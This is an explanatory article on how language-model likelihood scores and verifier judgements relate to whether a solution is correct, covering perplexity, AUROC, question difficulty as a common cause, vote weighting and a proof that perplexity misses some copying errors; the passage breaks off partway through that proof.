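# Likelihood scores and a language model's judgement of whether a solution is correct

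## Two scores a model can give a solution

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The probabilities also give two ways to score a solution to a problem, such as a trivia answer, a worked piece of mathematics or a program. The first score is the probability of the solution's text, given the question. The second comes from showing a model the finished solution and asking whether it is correct, and is based on the probability it assigns to answering "Yes".

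The first score takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes it while writing the solution. The second takes another call to a model, sometimes with pages of extra reasoning. The two scores can disagree, so the first can't always replace the second, and either can be high for a wrong solution or low for a correct one.

### The likelihood score

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the solution. Then, in the standard definition, which Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, also use,

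P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

For a solution of a few hundred tokens, this product is tiny, so people take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. That sum is the likelihood score, the log-probability of the solution's text given the question. It is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means the text is more probable.

Suppose a solution has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, so a model sampling from its distribution would write exactly this text about one time in three. The likelihood score is log 0.324, or −1.13.

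Because the score is a sum of log probabilities, extra tokens can only lower it. A 20-token solution with probability 0.8 at every token scores −4.46, while a 200-token solution with probability 0.95 at every token scores −10.26, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens. The longer solution then scores higher, at −0.05 compared with −0.22. For the four-token example, the mean is −0.28.

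Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. It is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, here e^0.28, or 1.33. Text that is more predictable to the model has lower perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that the way a model splits text into tokens affects perplexity, so perplexities from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

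The choice between sum and mean can change accuracy a lot. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the largest GPT-3 model on multiple-choice questions, taking the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage, accuracy was 57.6% with the sum and 77.2% with the mean. On the easy part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy was higher with the sum, at 73.5% compared with 67.0%.

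A model can score text it did not write, because anyone with access to its probabilities can run an existing text through it and read them off. A solution therefore has one likelihood score under the solver, the model that produced it, and another under the verifier, the model that checks it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the verifier's average score per token to measure how closely the two models' writing matches. Sometimes researchers have to use a third model. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5 as a grader in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. OpenAI's interface did not supply the likelihoods they needed, so they approximated them with those of Llama2-13B.

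### The verifier score and the verdict

A verifier reads the question, the proposed solution and a prompt such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its reply is a next token, so Yes and No each have a probability. The verifier score is the natural logarithm of the odds of Yes to No. If Yes gets 0.8 and No gets 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the score is 1.39. A score of zero means the two are equally likely, and a negative score means No is more likely. The score depends only on the ratio, so 0.6 for Yes and 0.15 for No, with the remaining probability on other words, also give 1.39. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, capitalised and not, before taking the ratio.

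A verdict also needs a threshold. The obvious choice is zero, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.5 when Yes and No share all the probability. An evaluator who worries more about missing errors than about rejecting correct solutions can set it higher. "Acceptance" means a final verdict that a solution is correct, even if that verdict is wrong.

Many verifiers write out reasoning before they answer. Lu and colleagues prompt the model to act as a teacher marking a student's work, give a step-by-step analysis, and end with "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. The verdict is whichever word the model writes, so there is no threshold to set. They sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so a second run could return a different verdict on the same solution.

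A judge is a model, similar to a verifier, that grades a response on a scale or picks the better of two. Much of the work on judges concerns tasks with no answer key, where human ratings take the place of correctness. Ohi and colleagues define likelihood bias as a judge's tendency to rate likely text higher, and unlikely text lower, than people do.

The trained verifier goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. The researchers trained one model to write solutions and sampled 100 of them for each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, so one that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems,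 they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But when a smaller verifier chose among more than 400 candidates, performance began to fall, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

A year later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, scored answers without a trained verifier. They showed a model its own proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability it assigned to (A) as the score, P(True). For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, meaning the probabilities did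 not match how often the answers were right. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, later combined the two approaches by training models to produce Yes or No as an ordinary next token, with or without written reasoning first.

### Four quantities that share a name

Papers use "likelihood" or "the model's probability" for at least four different things:

- the probability of the solution's text under the solving prompt, P(solution | question), whose logarithm is the likelihood score;
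- the probability of the same text inside a judging prompt, after instructions such as "evaluate this student's answer";
- the probability of the text with no question in front of it;
- the probability of the word Yes after the question, the solution and a request for a verdict.

The first two are easy to mix up because the solution's tokens are identical in both, but the probabilities differ because the context does. Students make mistakes, so a mistaken solution may well be more probable after an instruction to mark a student's work than after an instruction to solve the problem. Ohi and colleagues compute likelihood after the task instruction (for instance, to make a sentence grammatical) and the input, and they obtain the grade from a separate judging prompt. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise compute the perplexity of a response given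 the user's request. They measure the judge's preference separately, from the probabilities of the letters A and B after the judge has written an explanation.

The probability without a question measures how common a piece of wording is. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose among "Whirlpool bath", "Coffee cup", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but it is a rare phrase, and it also loses probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. They propose dividing the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". Equivalently, subtracting the second log probability from the first gives a frequency-corrected score.

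The probabilities of all possible texts must add up to 1, so a higher probability for "Bathtub" leaves less for "Whirlpool bath" and every other text. But a verifier checks each answer separately, so it can give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for both.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used language tasks to test whether a model's answer to a question about a text reflects the probability it assigns to that text. For example, one can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly, or quote the words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same probabilities if a model reported its own predictions perfectly, but they did not for the models tested. Direct measurement generally did as well as asking, or better. It is not always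 possible, because some models don't give users access to the probabilities. Two days before the paper's acceptance, OpenAI removed the option of reading arbitrary token log-probabilities from one of its models.

### When the model reasons first

For a model that writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, "the probability of the answer" is ambiguous again. Suppose a model faced with an arithmetic problem writes one of two chains. With probability 0.6 it sets the problem up correctly, and then gives the answer 42 with probability 0.99. With probability 0.4 it misreads a word, and then gives 42 with probability 0.05. After the first chain the answer 42 looks nearly certain, and after the second it looks like a blunder. Its probability over all chains is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05, about 0.61. In general, with r for a chain and a for an answer,

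P(a | x) = the sum over all chains r of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

A single run gives only the last factor, P(a | x, r), which is often close to 1 because the chain already contains the result. This factor measures whether the answer follows from the chain, so it can be as high for a bad chain as for a good one. Summing over all possible chains is infeasible, so in practice one samples a number of chains and averages the factor over them. The likelihood score of the full written solution, including the chain, is a different number and usually tiny.

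The probability of Yes has the same problem when a verifier reasons before answering. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability of Yes after one chain of reasoning from its average over many chains, usually 32. In one of their examples, a solution to a problem about the equation of a line contains an algebra error. In the printed chain, the verifier finds the error and answers No, but the average probability of Yes was 0.438, presumably because the verifier missed the error in many of the other chains.

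### Measuring the three relations

The ten solutions in this table are invented, and the verifier accepts those with a score above zero.

| Solution | Likelihood score | Correct? | Verifier score | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | yes | 3.0 | yes |
| B | −2 | yes | 2.1 | yes |
| C | −3 | yes | −0.4 | no |
| D | −4 | yes | 2.6 | yes |
| E | −5 | no | −1.5 | no |
| F | −6 | yes | 1.2 | yes |
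| G | −7 | no | −0.9 | no |
| H | −8 | no | 0.7 | yes |
| I | −9 | no | −2.2 | no |
| J | −10 | no | −1.1 | no |

The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here four of five, or 0.8. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, here one of five, or 0.2. Both depend on the threshold. Raising it to 1 makes the verifier reject the incorrect solution H without rejecting any more correct ones. Lowering it to −1 makes the verifier accept the correct solution C, but also the incorrect solution G.

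The gain from checking also depends on the solver. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the solver's accuracy before checking. In the table, the gain is 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.3. If the solver had been right 90% of the time, a verifier with the same two rates would have raised accuracy only to about 97%, a gain of 0.07.

The likelihood column has a correlation of 0.80 with correctness, counting correct as 1 and incorrect as 0. Correlation measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The correct solution has the higher likelihood in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, all except E and F, so the AUROC is 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC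 depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

It also matters which solutions are paired. Across a whole dataset, many pairs compare an answer to an easy question with an answer to a hard one. Those comparisons don't help someone choose among several answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping measure pairs from across the dataset and pairs from the same question separately, and get different results.

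The second relation is between likelihood and acceptance. Accepted solutions have a higher likelihood than rejected ones in 19 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.76, and the correlation is 0.45. Correct solutions in the table are mostly likely ones, and the verifier accepts mostly correct ones. A verifier that only tracked correctness, with a few random errors, would therefore produce similar figures, so they don't show that this verifier favours likely text.

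The third relation is between likelihood and acceptance among solutions of equal correctness. Among the five correct solutions, the verifier rejects only C, which has a lower likelihood than two of the accepted solutions and a higher likelihood than the other two. Among the five incorrect solutions, it accepts only H, which also ranks third in likelihood. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 in both groups, so likelihood does not help predict the verdict once correctness is fixed.

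A second verifier accepts A to E and rejects F to J. Like the first, it accepts four of the five correct solutions and one of the five incorrect ones, so its true positive rate, false acceptance rate and gain are the same. But its verdict is only a cutoff on likelihood, so the AUROC within each group is 1. Only the third relation distinguishes a verifier that ignores likelihood from one that uses likelihood alone and therefore tracks correctness only partly.

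Researchers hold correctness fixed in different ways. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a model's two scores will correlate more strongly when both are accurate, so they also compute the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers to questions about medical images, includes an analysis of wrong answers only, where every acceptance is a false acceptance. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found a real case much like the first verifier in the table. Likelihood helped to predict a model's verdicts overall, but not which of its own errors it would accept.

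Even the third relation does not prove causation. A sound derivation with a slip in its last line is probably both more likely as text and harder to recognize as wrong than a page of nonsense, so likelihood and acceptance could rise together among wrong solutions without one causing the other. To show that likelihood itself affects the verdict, researchers would have to change a solution's wording without changing its error.

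## When more likely solutions are also correct

Zenn and Geiping compare the likelihood of a model's solutions with their true correctness, without using a verifier. They find that more likely solutions are usually correct more often across many questions, but that on most tasks this doesn't hold among several solutions to the same question.

They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (here only algebra, anatomy and astronomy), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions about form, such as a word limit). The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and some were post-trained models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions.

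The solutions came from eight decoding methods, which are procedures for turning next-token probabilities into text. Four of them work on one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, while top-k, top-p and ε-sampling discard unlikely tokens by different rules. The other four look for whole solutions that are likely. Beam search extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the likeliest. Best-of-N draws N complete solutions and returns the likeliest. Two forms of power sampling are designed to draw each solution with a probability proportional to P(y | x)^α, where α > 1, so that likely solutions turn up more often than they normally would.

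To save computation, Zenn and Geiping cut solutions off at 3,072 tokens. Their main results leave out models that write long reasoning first, because these models often hit the limit before reaching an answer.

### Across questions and within one question

The first comparison is across questions, with the model, decoding method and dataset held fixed. Likelihood and correctness were most strongly correlated on MATH500. In the example that Zenn and Geiping plot in detail, from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. The decoding method made little difference, except for beam search, which their software runs with a correction for length.

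IFEval was the exception, because base models' more likely responses to its instructions were less often correct. Post-trained models showed a small positive correlation between likelihood and correctness. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few instructions in training, or may not distinguish likely responses that follow the formatting rules from likely responses that break them. For instance, if the prompt asks for a paragraph without commas, an ordinary paragraph with commas is incorrect even though it is likely text.

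The comparison within each question used 32 answers drawn at low temperature and a rank correlation between likelihood and correctness, which uses only the order of the likelihoods. The coefficients were spread about evenly on both sides of zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Questions that the model usually got right tended to have more positive coefficients, though with a lot of overlap. Answers drawn at low temperature resemble each other, so this test may have little chance of detecting a link between likelihood and correctness.

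Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar split in five models that do reason at length, using about 660,000 solutions to problems from GPQA-Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One of their scores is the average log-probability of the most likely token at each position. It differs slightly from length-normalised likelihood because the model does not always write the most likely token. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct solution had the higher score, averaged over the five models.

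| Dataset | Pairs from the same question | Pairs from different questions | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 0.488 | 0.739 | 0.737 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.501 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.532 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Average | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The same-question average is almost exactly at chance, but individual models differ. The value was 0.624 for the smaller of two Gemma 4 models and 0.416 for the larger, so the larger model's incorrect solutions tended to have higher likelihood scores than its correct ones.

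### Question difficulty as a common cause

The gap between the two comparisons makes sense if a question's difficulty affects both likelihood and accuracy. On an easy question, the model has usually learned one standard way to proceed and gives nearly all the probability to one continuation at most steps, so its solution has a high likelihood and is probably right. On a hard question, it spreads its probability over many continuations, so each solution has a lower likelihood, and more of the solutions are wrong. Likelihood and correctness are therefore correlated across questions, even if the more likely solutions to a given question are no more often correct than the less likely ones.

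Suppose a model writes ten solutions to an easy question and gets nine right, and all ten have a likelihood score of −20. It also writes ten solutions to a hard question and gets two right, and all ten score −60. Pairing each of the 11 correct solutions with each of the 9 incorrect ones gives 99 pairs. A pair with equal scores counts as half.

| Correct solution from | Incorrect solution from | Pairs | Pairs in which the correct one is likelier |
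| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | Hard question | 72 | 72 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 2 | 0 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 16 | 8 |
| All | All | 99 | 84.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 84.5 / 99, or 0.85, while within each question it is 0.5. The score can be used to tell which question the model has probably solved, because 90% of the high-scoring solutions are correct and only 20% of the low-scoring ones are. Choosing among the ten solutions to the hard question will give a correct one 20% of the time, with or without the score.

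In this example, both solutions come from the same question in a quarter of the pairs. This share shrinks as the number of questions grows. It was about 1% in Zhou and colleagues' data, so the last two columns of their table are nearly identical. A pooled AUROC of 0.697 would hardly have changed if the same-question AUROC had been 0.6 or 0.4.

A model's certainty early in a solution also reflects how difficult the question is, before it can indicate whether the solution is correct. Zhou and colleagues scored solutions by another measure of certainty, the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. The average gap over the first 1,000 tokens was about as good as the average over longer stretches for ranking questions by how often the model solved them. Short openings were close to useless for telling correct from incorrect solutions to the same question,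 and the last few hundred tokens did better.

The range of difficulty in a dataset also affects how well the score appears to predict accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher average gap also had the higher accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Some of the score's apparent strength had come from questions the model always got right or always got wrong.

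Length is another possible common cause, since hard questions may need longer solutions and every extra token lowers the likelihood score. It can't be the main one in Zenn and Geiping's data, because their rank correlations across questions hardly changed when they divided the score by the number of tokens.

### Why ten bins look better than single answers

The near-perfect correlation on MATH500 is between averages. Zenn and Geiping sorted the solutions by likelihood into ten bins of equal size, computed the mean likelihood and the accuracy in each bin, and correlated the ten pairs. Averaging removes most of the variation among individual solutions, but an evaluator deciding whether to trust a single solution still faces that variation.

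Binning can make a weak correlation look perfect. In an invented example, 1,000 solutions are sorted by likelihood into ten bins of 100. The least likely bin has 41 correct solutions, and each bin after it has two more, up to 59 in the most likely. Likelihood is constant within each bin and rises in equal steps from one bin to the next, so the ten averages lie on a straight line and the binned correlation is exactly 1. Across the 1,000 individual solutions, the correlation is 0.11 and the AUROC is 0.57.

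Zenn and Geiping also report rank correlations over individual solutions. These follow the same pattern across datasets and model families, including the negative values for base models on IFEval, but are less extreme. Binning therefore explains part of the link's apparent strength but not its direction. Because correctness takes only two values, even a score that ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one would have a rank correlation below 1, or about 0.87 if half the solutions were correct.

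The pooled AUROCs that Zhou and colleagues computed, which involve no bins, were 0.697 for the top-token score and 0.799 for the gap, suggesting a weaker relationship than the binned results do. Chi (2026), in *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, notes that AUROCs for scores of this kind range from about 0.55 to above 0.80, and asks how much of the spread comes from the way researchers evaluate them. One obvious possible cause is the mix of same-question and different-question pairs.

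### Making solutions more likely

Across a dataset, more likely solutions are more often correct. Zenn and Geiping tested whether making a model write more likely solutions also makes it more accurate. In the first of two tests, they kept the decoding method fixed and varied one of its settings, such as the temperature or the number of partial solutions kept in beam search. Moving the setting in one direction nearly always made the solutions more likely, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose, and no method behaved consistently across models and datasets.

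Second, Zenn and Geiping compared methods, using low-temperature sampling as the baseline and choosing each method's best setting after seeing the results. Many methods produced solutions that were both more likely and more accurate, especially on MATH500, while others produced solutions that were more likely but less accurate. Even with the best settings, no method reliably beat the baseline across datasets.

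In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Zenn and Geiping write that power sampling often gives solutions that are more likely and more correct than the baseline's, while beam search and best-of-N often give solutions that are more likely but less correct. They are more guarded about power sampling in the full paper. In the results reported there, beam search usually produced text that was less likely than the baseline's, perhaps because of the length correction.

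For power sampling, one can write down exactly when more likelihood brings more accuracy. Let f(y) be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, so that the average of f is the accuracy on that question. Zenn and Geiping give the general formula

d/dα E[f(y)] = Cov(f(y), log P(y | x)),

where both the average and the covariance are over solutions drawn by power sampling with exponent α. Raising α slightly therefore raises accuracy on a question if correct solutions to that question are likelier than incorrect ones on average, and lowers it if they are less likely. The link across different questions does not appear in the formula at all.

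Suppose a model can write only three solutions to a question. One is incorrect and has probability 0.4, and the other two reach the correct answer by different routes and have probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. With α = 2, the weights become 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and accuracy falls to 53%. With α = 4, accuracy falls to 39%, and a method that always returns the most likely solution is always wrong. This happens because the correct answer's probability is split between two solutions, each less likely than the incorrect one.

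### The link is stronger where the model is more accurate

The correlation across questions was higher where accuracy was higher. Comparing the two across combinations of model, method and dataset, Zenn and Geiping found a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. A plausible reason is that when a model has learned a strong habit, it puts most of its probability on one continuation, and the habit is usually a correct procedure on tasks the model is good at. On tasks it is bad at, the habit may be a common mistake or, as with the base models on IFEval, not following the instructions.

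The points in these plots are not independent, though, because they cluster by dataset, and a few of the six datasets could account for much of the trend. MATH500 stands out with a strong link and IFEval with a negative one, for reasons that may have little to do with accuracy.

Some independent support comes from *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, a study of 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probability of a model's top option predicted correctness better for more accurate models, but those models were not better calibrated.

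This dependence on accuracy matters for proposals to improve a model by training it on its own most likely outputs. If the model is poor at a task, those outputs may be its most ingrained errors, and training would reinforce them. Zenn and Geiping tried one round of such training on the Qwen3 base models. Training on solutions from power sampling often helped on MATH500, but results on other datasets were mixed.

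### Weighting votes by likelihood

A common way to combine several solutions to one question is to take the final answer that most of them reach. This majority vote, called self-consistency, needs no verifier. In the three-solution example above, it would usually find the correct answer because it adds together the votes from the two routes. One could also weight each vote by the solution's probability, which would help if more likely solutions to the same question were more often correct.

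Zenn and Geiping compared plain majority votes with weighted ones, using the Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU. For solutions drawn at low temperature, the plain vote usually did better, as one would expect if likelihood does little to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same question. For solutions drawn by power sampling, weighting made no consistent difference.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found a more favourable result. They tested nine models on two mathematics datasets and two broader reasoning datasets, weighting each solution's vote by its length-normalised probability. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy by a relative 0.8% with ten solutions per question and 1.1% with five. In pairs of solutions to the same question, the correct one had the higher length-normalised probability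 59.0% of the time. For P(True), the model's own probability that its solution is correct, the figure was 62.3%. Weighting votes by P(True) also raised accuracy more, by 1.1% with ten solutions and 1.6% with five.

The scale of the weights may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose two 400-token solutions have likelihood scores of −100 and −120. If the vote weights them by raw probability, the first counts e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as much as the second, and the vote amounts to picking the most likely solution. If it uses length-normalised probability instead, the weights are 0.78 and 0.74, which is almost a plain majority vote.

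Taubenfeld and colleagues then tuned how sharply the weights should differ, separately for each model, on a tenth of the data. At one extreme, the method becomes a plain majority vote, so tuning can turn off the likelihood weighting where it doesn't help. They still found a smaller benefit without tuning, so tuning doesn't explain the whole benefit. Their choice of tasks may also matter, because half of their datasets are mathematics, where Zenn and Geiping also found a link between likelihood and correctness within questions.

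Voting results are only indirect evidence about the scores. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with four solutions that share one wrong answer and a fifth that is correct. Even if the scores rank the correct solution first, giving it weight 2 and the others weight 1, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. In their experiments with 256 solutions per question, weights based on the gap in the last 500 tokens raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.71%. These weights used only the rank of each solution, so no single solution could dominate the vote.

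### Grammar, where matched pairs work

Research on grammar has found the opposite pattern. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested models on minimal pairs, where two sentences differ by one small grammatical change. The models tested in English, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, ignoring the pairing, none of five probability-based scores, including one that corrects for common wording, had an AUROC above 0.75.

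Their explanation starts from the message that a sentence conveys. People talk about one moon more often than about several, and GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". If m is the message and errors are rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly P(m), and the probability of its ungrammatical partner is roughly P(m) times a small factor for the error. Within a pair, P(m) cancels and leaves only the error factor, but it does not cancel between unrelated sentences because their messages differ.

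Suppose the error factor is one in a thousand. A common message has probability 10⁻⁸ in its grammatical form and 10⁻¹¹ in its ungrammatical form, and a rare message has 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷. The grammatical sentence is more likely in both matched pairs. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is a thousand times more likely than the grammatical one with the rare message, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Hu and colleagues conclude that poor separation of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pool does not show that a model has not learned grammar.

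Both cases fit one simple decomposition of a text's log-probability:

log-probability = a part shared by the matched texts + an effect of correctness + everything else.

In the grammar study, the shared part is the probability of the message. It varies a great deal and has no necessary connection with grammaticality, so it mostly adds noise when sentences are pooled. Matching sentences in minimal pairs removes that noise, because the two sentences differ in little besides the error, and this makes the error's effect easier to see.

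The part of the likelihood score shared by solutions to the same question reflects the question's difficulty, which does predict correctness. Comparing those solutions with each other removes that information. The comparison is also very noisy, because two sampled solutions can differ in length, wording, method and the order of their steps, as well as in correctness.

The origin of the errors may also matter. Linguists write ungrammatical sentences to break a rule that the model's training text almost always follows. In these experiments, the model generates the incorrect solutions, and it tends to make only mistakes to which it assigns a reasonably high likelihood. A closer counterpart to a minimal pair would be a correct solution and a copy with one step changed.

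## Errors that a high average likelihood can hide

Suppose a correct solution has 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99 each, and someone changes one digit to a digit with probability 0.01. For simplicity, assume the other probabilities stay the same. The solution is now wrong, but its perplexity has only risen from 1.010 to 1.015.

Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one wrong digit with a probability of 0.01, and the other 999 tokens average 0.99. The wrong digit contributes log 0.01, or −4.61, to the likelihood score, and the other tokens contribute −10.04. The total is −14.65, or −0.0146 per token, which gives a perplexity of e^0.0146, or 1.015. A correct solution with an unusual method or odd wording might average 0.9 per token, which gives a perplexity of 1/0.9, or 1.11. Choosing the solution with the lower perplexity would therefore select the incorrect one.

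The longer the solution, the less the same error matters to the average:

| Tokens | Perplexity without the error | Perplexity with it | Likelihood score without the error | Likelihood score with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.010 | 1.599 | −0.10 | −4.70 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.058 | −1.01 | −5.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.010 | 1.015 | −10.05 | −14.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.010 | 1.011 | −100.50 | −105.10 |

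In the sum, the error lowers the likelihood score by 4.6 regardless of the solution's length, but every other token lowers the score too. About 457 extra tokens at 0.99 lower it as much as the wrong digit does, so a correct solution with 1,500 such tokens scores −15.08, below the wrong solution with 1,000. The sum therefore penalises a solver for spelling out its steps or checking its work. The unusual solution still scores poorly, at −105.4 for 1,000 tokens.

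A wrong digit with probability 0.01 is also a favourable case for likelihood scores, because a solver would rarely write it. If a solver habitually makes some arithmetic mistake, the wrong digit might have probability 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the right one. Both the sum and the average then favour the wrong digit.

### Dividing by length can overcorrect

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how these scores change with output length for Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 examples from each of several datasets. Longer outputs looked less certain under the summed score, as expected, but more certain under perplexity, so dividing by length had reversed the bias instead of removing it. One likely reason is that later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use.

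In translation, the score's trend with length is misleading because quality hardly depended on length. The trend is more misleading on the GSM8K math problems, where longer solutions tended to be wrong more often but had lower perplexity. Vashurin and colleagues propose fitting a straight line to the score as a function of length and keeping only the difference from that line. For mathematics and summarisation, where quality does vary with length, they also fit a line to quality and add that trend back into the score. Fitting this second line requires a set of outputs whose quality is already known.

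### Looking for the weakest stretch

One can score a solution by the part where the model was least certain, instead of averaging over the whole solution. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages a confidence measure over overlapping windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and scores a solution by its least confident tenth of windows. It also tries the confidence of the last 2,048 tokens as a score. On 30 competition problems with 4,096 solutions each, both scores separated correct from incorrect solutions better than the overall average did.

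The gains in voting were less consistent. With 512 solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a majority vote was right on 69.6% of the problems from the HMMT 2025 competition. Weighting votes by average confidence gave 69.9%, and keeping only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings gave 83.9%. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. The 83.9% is also hard to attribute to the local score alone, because the vote weighted by average confidence discarded no solutions. When the filter kept 90% of the solutions, accuracy was again 69.9%.

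*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the score from the least confident tenth depends strongly on the window length. Even at the best window length, this score separated correct from incorrect solutions less well than NeuralConf, which uses the sequence of confidence values.

None of this would catch the wrong digit in the opening example. A window of 2,048 tokens is longer than the whole solution. The confidence measure of Fu and colleagues uses the probabilities of the top few candidates at each position, regardless of which one the model then writes. It can therefore find a passage where the model was uncertain, but not an error at a position where the model was confident.

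### A string that a model copies wrongly

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a broad class of models must make some errors that barely affect perplexity. They use a copying task in which the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, such as 01010|, and has to write the same bits again. They calculate the perplexity of the correct answer from the probability the model gives each correct bit, given the bits the model itself has written so far.

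The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions.
- Its position embeddings, the numbers that encode where each token stands, are compact. In practice this means that they stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, which is true of most embeddings in common use.
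- The model decodes greedily, always writing the most probable bit.
- No probability falls below some tiny floor, so the logarithms stay finite.
- There is an infinite string α whose every initial stretch the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below 1/2.

The main tool is a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the model's next-token probabilities for two prompts of equal length differ by at most ε whenever the prompts end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions. The same δ works for prompts of every length.

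Roughly, this is because a Transformer combines information by taking weighted averages over positions. With bounded embeddings, no weight can exceed another by more than a fixed factor, so one token among thousands has little influence. The first few positions are the difficult part of the proof, because they average over very few tokens and changing one token can affect them strongly.

The copying result then takes four steps:

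1. Take the first N bits of α and flip one of them to get a new string, β. For large N, the two prompts differ in a tiny share of their positions.
2. By continuity, the model's probabilities after reading β are almost the same as after reading α. Each bit of α therefore still has a probability above 1/2.
3. Greedy decoding writes α again, which is the wrong answer because it misses the flipped bit.
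4. In the correct copy of β, all the bits except the flipped one have nearly the same probabilities as before. The flipped bit adds one large but bounded penalty, and dividing by N makes its effect as small as one likes.

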